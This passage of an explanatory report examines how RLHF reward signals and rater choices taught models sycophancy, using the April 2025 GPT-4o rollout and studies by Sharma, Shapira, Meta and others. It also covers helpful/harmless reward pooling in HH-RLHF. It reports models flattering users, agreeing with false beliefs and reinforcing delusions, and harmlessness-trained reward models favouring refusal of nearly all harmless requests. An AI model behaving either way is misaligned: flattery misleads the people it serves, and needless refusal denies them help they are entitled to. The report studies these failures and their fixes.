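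The experiment supports the view that weights matter. Han and colleagues found that they could limit the problem just by trying several weights and choosing a moderate one. They explain the loss of helpfulness by saying that the amount of optimization is fixed, so a larger share for one reward leaves less for the others. This explanation resembles OpenAI's diagnosis.

But the experiment also shows a flaw in the signal. In the failure that Gao and colleagues studied, the proxy score rises while the score from the judge it imitates falls. At Meta, the users whose reactions the reward model predicted gave more hearts, even as the separate helpfulness score fell. Users in OpenAI's A/B test also preferred the flattering version, so the thumbs reward may have predicted their clicks quite well. In both cases, the larger error seems to be the gap between what people click on and what makes a good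 answer, although the repeated goodbyes look more like ordinary overoptimization.

### Could the same votes have stopped the launch?

The agreement test has a mixed result. The thumbs reward would still have favored flattery if every user had been a copy of someone who enjoys it, but probably not if every user had been a copy of someone who complained after the launch. The failure could therefore have happened without disagreement among users, though the mix of users may have affected how bad it was.

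For the rule test, we can treat the launch as an election between the old and new models. Users in the A/B test mostly preferred the new model, so majority vote, Borda count and the other standard rules would all have chosen it.

A rule that favors the existing model could have blocked the launch. If 60% of users preferred the update, for example, a two-thirds requirement would have stopped it. OpenAI hasn't published the actual margin. The requirement would also block a useful update with 60% support, because the votes don't show whether people liked the new model for its flattery or its competence.

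Developers could also count a thumbs-down more heavily, since OpenAI says that one usually means something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 flattering answers get 30 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, while 1,000 candid ones get 20 and 4. The candid answers score higher only if each thumbs-down counts more than ten times as much as a thumbs-up. At that weight both totals are negative, so dull answers that nobody rated would score higher than either kind.

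Giving more weight to vulnerable users might not help either, because a rule can protect a group only if its votes reflect the harm to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Users like these might have voted for the flattering model more enthusiastically than anyone.

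The A/B test was also a weak check on the thumbs reward, because thumbs ratings are one of the metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings has an advantage on such a test even if its answers are no better.

The launch decision supports the aggregation explanation more than the training does. OpenAI had opinions from both users and expert testers, and it let the users' opinions prevail. In this respect the case passes the rule test, because applying a different rule to the same judgments, such as giving the testers a veto, could have stopped the release. But a veto would only have kept the sycophantic model from the public, and OpenAI would still have had to fix its training.

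### Social choice or tuning?

Whether weighting reward signals is a social choice problem depends partly on where the signals come from. At Meta, expert annotators supplied the helpfulness ratings and ordinary users supplied the hearts, so raising the weight on hearts gave users more influence relative to annotators. If OpenAI's primary signal also came from human raters, its weights determined how much influence each group had. If that signal came from an AI judge or an automatic check, OpenAI was combining people's approval with a different kind of measurement.

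Even when both signals come from people, developers can treat choosing the weights as ordinary tuning if they have an independent standard for the result. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, was such a standard and already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI could have tried several weights and measured how often the resulting models flattered people. It would not have needed to decide whose preferences deserved more influence, because flattery was a fault under the Model Spec no matter who enjoyed it.

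How warm a chatbot should be is harder to settle this way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a personality they were attached to, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI had already noted after the April rollback that one default could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It promised a choice of personalities and said it was exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on the default. Lambert likewise sees a structural limitation in optimizing one default model for so many people. Offering different tones can resolve much of this disagreement, but encouraging a delusion is still unsafe when the tone is friendly.

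This case meets the measurement test most clearly, because a reward that penalized sycophancy, or that tracked whether users still valued an answer weeks later, could have avoided the failure with the same users and the same way of combining their votes. Ratings from people other than the user who wrote the prompt might also have helped. Whether to call the fault rater bias or proxy error depends on what users want on reflection. If they still want flattery, OpenAI was overruling their taste; otherwise, their clicks were a poor measure of what they wanted.

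Clearer instructions would probably have helped less than better rewards. The Model Spec's guidance did not prevent the sycophancy, because the rewards encouraged it. OpenAI says its Sunday-night edit to the system prompt reduced much of the harm, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts have less effect than further training. The thumbs buttons may have been a vaguer instruction than the Model Spec, since a click can mean an answer was correct, kind or merely pleasant. A more specific question might have produced better data, but people can't easily report harm they haven't noticed.

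### What changed afterward

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. That August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

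For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On offline tests, where lower scores are better, the main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This is what the measurement test predicts, although GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI was also measuring something it had directly trained the model to reduce, so independent results are more convincing.

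In 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported a similar improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reinforced possible delusions and unhealthy attachment less often.

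The improvement has not been steady on every related measure. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its responses in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers the two largely comparable and saw no increase in bad responses in tests with real users. The system card lists no separate test for sycophancy.

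Milder flattery also persisted. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that users disagreed about whether ChatGPT still flattered them. In an informal test, ChatGPT said it agreed with "part of" the claim that social media makes people happier, but answered "Broadly, yes" to the opposite claim. On October 29, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for users of ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans to make its answers shorter and less flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*.

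## Whether raters, reward models or instructions teach models to agree with users

Trained models tend to agree with users, possibly because raters prefer answers that agree with the person asking. Reward models may also learn agreement as a shortcut, even from sound ratings, and the instructions for an AI judge may unintentionally reward it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is not enough on its own to establish the cause. Researchers have found some evidence for all three explanations, and they disagree most about how much raters contribute.

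### What raters rewarded in HH-RLHF

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 and that later studies still use.

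They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the part of the dataset that raters judged for helpfulness. GPT-4 recorded which response in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

P(first response beats second) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if the first response has more of that feature, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

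Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response won, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. Each feature's effect was small, changing a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped responses win, but the formula weighs it separately, so the effect of agreement doesn't merely reflect that users are often right. This conclusion depends on how well GPT-4 could judge what was true.

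Optimizing against these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell, but two of the three rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed too. The researchers also got less sycophantic responses from the same reward model, without new ratings or a new way of combining them, by putting a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it was scoring.

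They also wrote a test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers chose between a persuasive, sycophantic answer that defended the misconception and an answer that explained why it was wrong. The workers had not written the prompts and were told not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

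Sharma and colleagues suggest that combining more people's judgments could improve the reward, but whether it does depends on how many raters are wrong. If each rater independently picks the correction 70% of the time, a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. If each rater picks it only 40% of the time, the majority picks it 32% of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces scattered errors but strengthens an error that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that screening raters by how often they agree with one another doesn't remove a shared error either.

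### From biased choices to a sycophantic model

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how a preference for agreement among raters reaches the trained model. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. If training reaches the ideal solution π ∝ π_base · exp(β r), then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z.

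The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses, and Z is the average of exp(β r) over the same responses. When agreeing responses tend to get more weight than corrections, the covariance is positive and training makes the model more sycophantic.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. Agreeing responses score 1 and corrections score 0. With β = 1, each agreeing response has a weight of e, or about 2.72, and each correction has a weight of 1. The average weight Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.275. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a rise of about 20 percentage points, so the trained model agrees about 40% of the time. The table gives the results for other values of β and for a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time.

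| Optimization strength β | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |

A model that gives high probability to its factual answers rarely agrees with users who contradict them, so moderate training has little agreement to amplify and hardly affects the model. Strong training can still make it sycophantic.

When β is small, only the mean reward gap matters, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus that of corrections. If this gap is positive, sycophancy rises at first. With a larger β, rare responses with very high scores can reverse the direction. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, 95% of corrections score 0, and the other 5% score 3. The mean gap favors agreement by 0.85, and with β = 1 agreement rises from 20% to 26%. With β = 2 it falls to 8%, because the corrections that score 3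 now get most of the probability.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap back to the raters. Only pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them can create it. For each mixed pair, the researchers take P, the share of raters who pick the agreeing response, and calculate log(P / (1 − P)). Their bias statistic is the average over all mixed pairs. If the raters' choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, this statistic equals the mean reward gap. The gap of 1 in the example would arise if 73% of raters picked the agreeing response in every mixed pair.

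Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of the comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

This analysis creates difficulties for both sides of the dispute. The trained model becomes sycophantic even when the reward model, given unlimited data and capacity, learns exactly what raters want. This challenges the simplest skeptical account, that the reward model fails to learn raters' preferences, so Shapira and colleagues locate the cause in the preferences themselves. The result also challenges the aggregation account, because a panel of identical raters with this bias would produce the same model. If 73% of raters pick the agreeing response in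 every mixed pair, majority vote and Borda count both put agreement first.

Social choice theorists could still argue that how preferences are combined matters here, because the equality between the bias statistic and the reward gap requires choices that fit a Bradley-Terry model, and raters who hold different values can break this condition. Shapira and colleagues prove that the two still have the same sign if the bias is large compared with the model's errors in predicting mixed pairs. They also construct an example with four responses where the signs differ, with the bias statistic favoring agreement by 0.32 and the fitted reward favoring correction by 0.07. The majority preferences in that example form a cycle, so the fitting method determines which kind of response gets the higher reward. The example shows that the signs can differ, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens with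 real ratings of sycophantic answers.

### How many prompts reward the error

To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections.

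The sign of the gap also predicted the effect of optimization. Picking the best answer from a larger set of responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and more truthful on the others. This could help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results with Claude 2, which may have depended on the prompts they used.

The 30–40% figure is less reliable because Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses. One told the model to support the user, and the other told it to put accuracy first. The agreeing responses may therefore have sounded warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have been scoring that. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they did not control for length or sentiment.

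The other weakness, which is more important for this question, is that the experiment measured reward models' scores but never asked people to judge the same responses. It therefore can't distinguish raters' bias from reward models' errors, and the claim that raters are the source rests mainly on the theorems. A bias in the ratings would explain why the three models gave similar results even though the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. But all three are small by current standards and could have learned the same shortcut.

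### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can correct the score. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β r) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the example with a gap of 1, λ is 1 for every β, and the trained model agrees 20% of the time, as before training. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, so it should keep most of what the model learned from the other preferences.

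The penalty leaves the original 20% in place. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and models can endorse those beliefs by leaving things out. Training against a faulty detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

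This repair is still promising by the measurement test, but it works by overruling the raters. Someone has to decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for beliefs about muscle and fat but much harder for political ones.

### Separating warranted agreement from flattery

A preference for answers that agree with the user isn't always a bias. Suppose 80% of users' claims are correct, and a rater always picks the more accurate response. When one response agrees with the user and the other disagrees, the rater will pick the one that agrees 80% of the time. Researchers who counted agreement without checking the claims would call this rater sycophantic.

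In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study published in October, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore first had an AI grader sort users' claims into seven categories, such as valid, invalid, contested, and unverifiable. The grader also placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It then flagged agreement as inappropriate when a response went along with a claim that called for correction. In a check of 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

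They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement only.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
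|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Raters also disliked responses that wrongly contradicted the user. Preferred responses were less likely to do this, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being corrected when right, and a penalty on all agreement would also penalize models for agreeing with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter.

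That is fair, but the last column understates the bias. In about 85% of HH-RLHF pairs, the two responses did not differ in inappropriate agreement, so raters could not show a preference for or against it. Only the preferred response agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 6.4%. When the responses differed, raters therefore picked the inappropriately agreeing one 58% of the time. The same calculation gives 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment.

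In a Bradley-Terry model, 58% corresponds to a score gap of 0.32. If the starting model agrees inappropriately 20% of the time, that gap raises the rate to 26% with β = 1 and to 55% with β = 5. This estimate is rough because it treats all prompts alike and the responses also differed in other ways. Still, it shows that the Meta figures and the theorems are compatible, since a preference that is barely visible in a whole dataset can become a serious fault if training optimizes strongly for it.

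The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the agreeability gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). A general human love of flattery would not produce this pattern. The raters, prompts and instructions all differed between datasets, and the study can't show which mattered most.

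Sound ratings can also produce a sycophantic reward model. The accurate rater in the example picks the agreeing response 80% of the time, so a reward model that can't check facts may learn to reward agreement, even with the 20% of claims that are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this but could not test it because they did not train any models on the three datasets. This would be proxy error, and a reward model that knew more facts would reduce it without any change in the votes.

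### Instructions for AI judges

Models can learn to agree with users without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with an AI judge, to see whether well-meant grading instructions could reward agreement. From a list of 3,602 values, they selected 20 that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one favoring the value and one favoring its opposite. The request to Claude Opus did not mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

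After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the favorable rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite rubrics. The difference, 2.95 points before rounding, had grown steadily from 0.34 points after 10 steps and was in the same direction for all 20 values. But a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so the favorable rubrics added only about 2 points to that. The researchers also picked another 20 values at random, and these produced differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy, but it gives little evidence of how often rubrics in commercial training do.

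Each model had a single judge, so disagreement between judges can't have caused the difference. Better instructions would have helped, but the vagueness was in the names of the values, not in the rubrics. "Supportiveness" doesn't specify whether an assistant should correct a mistake, and Claude Opus decided in favor of agreement when it wrote the rubric.

However, clear instructions don't always work. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Gemma, an open model from Google, choose between responses according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper proposes restricting the weights so that behaviors listed as undesirable can never raise the score. Like the agreement penalty, this corrects the reward without changing the judgments.

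### User profiles

Models can also become more sycophantic without further training. In the last part of the Meta study, 14 models answered about 3,300 prompts designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without extra information about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the user's own profile from the question, the rate was only 2.4 points above normal.

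The three causes can't be ranked by these numbers, because the 6.97 and 2.95 points measure how models behave, while the 2.3 points for HH-RLHF measure which responses raters preferred before any training. The profiles were also synthetic, and the prompts were written to fit them, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect smaller effects in ordinary use.

The votes behind each model were the same with and without the profile, so how they were counted can't explain the change between the two conditions. Training may still have made the models sensitive to profiles. A developer could reduce the problem by withholding the profile when a question calls for a factual correction.

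### Who should label the answers

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer a response that agrees with a false belief. Raters may think agreeing is kinder to the user, even if they know the belief is false, or they may hold the belief themselves. The second reason leads to the conjecture that models should become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because people who state a misconception usually believe it.

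The choice of raters could strongly affect how often a model agrees with users. Suppose 20% of people hold a certain misconception. They pick the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else picks that answer 30% of the time. If people who hold the misconception write the prompts and rate the answers themselves, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If other people rate the answers, it wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. Suppose also that the starting model agrees 20% of the time and β = 2. Although each person's preferences are the same in both cases, training raises agreement to 80% when the prompt writers rate the answers and lowers it to 10% when other people do.

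Outside raters help less when the misconception is common. If 60% of people hold it, the answer that agrees with it wins 60% of comparisons among outside raters too. The developer then needs experts or raters who can look things up. The hard misconceptions in the Sharma experiment may be common ones, since the raters struggled with them even though they had not written the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture. The Meta figures fit it in one respect, because Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own prompts, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, whose crowd workers judged responses as if they had written the requests. A proper test would have the author of each prompt and other people rate the same answers, then train a reward model on each set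 of ratings.

There is better evidence that users like sycophantic answers, including the *Science* study of people's willingness to apologize. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths (2026), describes other research in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Their own experiment suggests why users may not notice the drawbacks. They asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave another example.

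Among people who got random examples that followed the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with only 5.9% of those who got the chatbot's normal behavior. About as few discovered it when the researchers told the chatbot to give examples that fit the person's guess. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 has learned almost nothing but feels more certain. Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would make this mistake if they assumed that the examples were unbiased. Such users' ratings of the conversation would not reveal the problem.

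For other questions, the user who wrote the prompt is the best judge. Only the person who asked for a wedding speech knows whether it sounds right, and outside raters would judge it by their own taste. Developers could therefore have users rate tone and usefulness, and have outside raters with access to sources rate factual accuracy.

The choice of raters is part of designing aggregation only if the term is used broadly. Conitzer and colleagues would include it, much as the study of elections includes who may vote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, likewise treats collecting preferences from a wider range of people as part of alignment. Under the rule test, replacing authors with outsiders doesn't count as a new rule. But if a developer has ratings from both groups, deciding how much weight to give each is a choice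 of rule.

Giving more weight to more accurate raters can sometimes overcome a bias that most raters share. Suppose raters choose between a response that corrects a user's mistake and one that agrees with it. If 40% of raters pick the correction 90% of the time and the other 60% pick it 20% of the time, the correction wins 48% of comparisons. If the more accurate raters' votes count double, it wins 60% of the weighted vote. But the developer needs test questions with known answers to find those raters, and could use the same answers to correct the reward directly.

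## Helpful and harmless ratings pooled in one reward model

The experiment most often cited as a failure of aggregation uses HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell trained one reward model on the dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings together. This model scored harmful answers above safe ones far more often than a model trained on the harmlessness ratings alone.

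### Two questions in one dataset

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowd workers chat with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the other one counts as preferred.

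The first batch was nearly balanced, with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches, which used better models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, so about 73% of all the comparisons were about helpfulness. Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

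The harmlessness part contains few good answers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-labeled a sample of its preferred conversations. The model declined to go along with the request or explained why it was harmful in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it failed to give a meaningful answer, and in 43.7% the preferred response was itself harmful, though less so than the alternative.

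### What the reward model does not see

The hidden context in HH-RLHF is whether the rater was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, since the reward model receives only the conversation and the response. In other datasets, the hidden context could be a momentary error of judgment or something only the rater could see, such as the date.

Suppose a dangerous request has three possible responses: a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. Raters always rank them in that order when asked about helpfulness and in reverse when asked about harmlessness. If half the comparisons come from each question, every response wins half the time. A standard reward model fit ranks responses by Borda count, which here is their win rate, so all three get the same score. If 73% of the comparisons come from the helpfulness question, the full answer ranks first.

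This example assumes that the prompt doesn't reveal whether raters were asked about helpfulness or harmlessness. In HH-RLHF it often does, because the helpfulness data consists mostly of innocent requests and the harmlessness data mostly of provocations. Siththaranjan and colleagues discovered this when they first trained on the original labels. The pooled model scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts by helpfulness.

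To emphasize the effect of hidden context, they therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset using the opposite question, after which the prompt no longer revealed which question had been used. The published results come from this altered dataset, so they don't measure how much harm pooling does with HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it.

### The experiment

The researchers trained three reward models by fine-tuning Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They tested each on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, where one response was safe and the other harmful. They also checked how often each model agreed with human raters about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

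| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model's error rate is close to 28%, the midpoint of the other two models' rates. It was much safer than the model trained only on helpfulness labels, but it still preferred the harmful answer almost seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness labels. The harmlessness-only model, however, did no better than chance on ordinary requests.

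### Scoring a response with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that response y beats y′ is

P(y beats y′) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(y′)²)),

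where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. When an ensemble of reward models disagrees because data are scarce, more data can settle the matter. Here the spread comes from conflicting labels, so it remains even with unlimited data.

The cautious variant ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, which is about μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the mean would put the harmful answer first, but the cautious variant puts the safe answer first because its 1st percentile is −0.7, compared with −3.7 for the harmful answer.

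| Reward model trained on both kinds of labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness raters |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the penalty for responses with a wide range, both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from that penalty. The penalty helps only if harmful answers have wider ranges than safe ones. In the example with exactly reversed rankings, the full answer and the refusal would have equally wide ranges, so the penalty could not separate them.

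The penalty also applies to any response that people value differently. In the Pell Grant example, the information is worth 10 to low-income users and −1 to everyone else, so the 1st percentile of its value is −1. A cautious reward model would therefore favor hiding the information, as a majority vote would.

The method can at least detect that hidden information affected the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. The version with normal distributions gave 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave the lowest share for the pooled data.

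### One rater could produce the same conflict

An and Du count this work as evidence for their voting account, but the conflicting "votes" in the experiment are answers to two different questions, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. One consistent person answering both would produce the same conflict, so by the agreement test, disagreement among people did not cause the failure.

A developer who knows which question each rater answered can train two reward models, or train one and include the question in its input. If the developer could also sort prompts perfectly, using the harmlessness model for jailbreaks and the helpfulness model for everything else, the error rate on jailbreaks would be 3.7% and agreement on ordinary prompts would be 72.6%. Both figures are better than any pooled model in the experiment achieved. Sorting would be imperfect in practice, but the model trained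 on the original labels had apparently learned to do something similar by itself.

Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use separate models, but say that developers often lack the necessary labels, for instance when raters interpret the same instructions differently without saying so. This is a good reason to want a method that works without labels, but it doesn't apply to which question raters were asked in HH-RLHF, because Anthropic recorded that.

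It may apply within the harmlessness part. In both versions, the share of explained variation was lower there than for helpfulness, so something besides the question may have been hidden. The workers were given no definition of harm and could have used different ones, which would be real disagreement. Careless ratings, or differences between GPT-3.5's labels and the workers', could also have lowered the share.

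This case partly passes the rule test, since the cautious variant treats the same labels differently and nearly halves the error rate. But the rule it changes combines objectives rather than different people's preferences. Clearer instructions might have avoided the conflict earlier. Bai and colleagues regretted asking workers to choose the more harmful response and recommended that others have workers choose the better one throughout. If the instructions also asked for one overall judgment, each worker would decide how to weigh help against harm. Workers would probably weigh them differently, and the rule for combining their preferences would then matter.

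### Retests with the original labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues used their reward models to score finished responses but did not train a chatbot with them. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three language models with under 3 billion parameters on the original labels, using a method that learns directly from comparisons. The models refused 0.1% to 1.4% of unsafe prompts after training on helpfulness data alone, and 44% to 63% after training on the full dataset.

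Pooled data can therefore teach a model to refuse. But the researchers counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and the models had also learned to apologize for not understanding. They didn't train a model on harmlessness data alone, so their experiment can't show how much pooling reduced safety.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) compares 54 reward models trained on helpfulness ratings, harmlessness ratings or both. The models were built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. On dangerous requests, the harmlessness models scored the refusal higher 95.8% of the time, the helpfulness models 0.2% and the pooled models 41.6%. The pooled models did much better on offensive requests, at 87.0%. The harmlessness models' results are not a realistic target, because in one test these models also scored refusal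 higher for nearly all the harmless requests.

These results suggest that pooling can do damage even when the prompt offers clues about the question. The models may have made so little use of those clues because they were small, since Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled the mixture better. When harmlessness comparisons were given ten times as much weight, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that large models may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly.

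Tanwar and Atanasova also found that about half of the neurons most active for either objective were active for both, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the pooled models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from the two kinds of single-objective model into the pooled ones. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two sources tended to push the pooled model in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tasks the effects showed little pattern. Small models may therefore fail partly because of limited capacity, which a larger model could fix with the same labels combined in the same way.

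In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried another approach that needs no record of the question. They start with many candidate reward functions and put the comparisons in random order. They keep the candidates that get the first comparison right, then those that also get the second right, and so on, skipping any comparison that every remaining candidate fails. Repeating this with new random orders selects a varied set, in which some candidates favor helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers then make small random changes to the selected candidates and start again.

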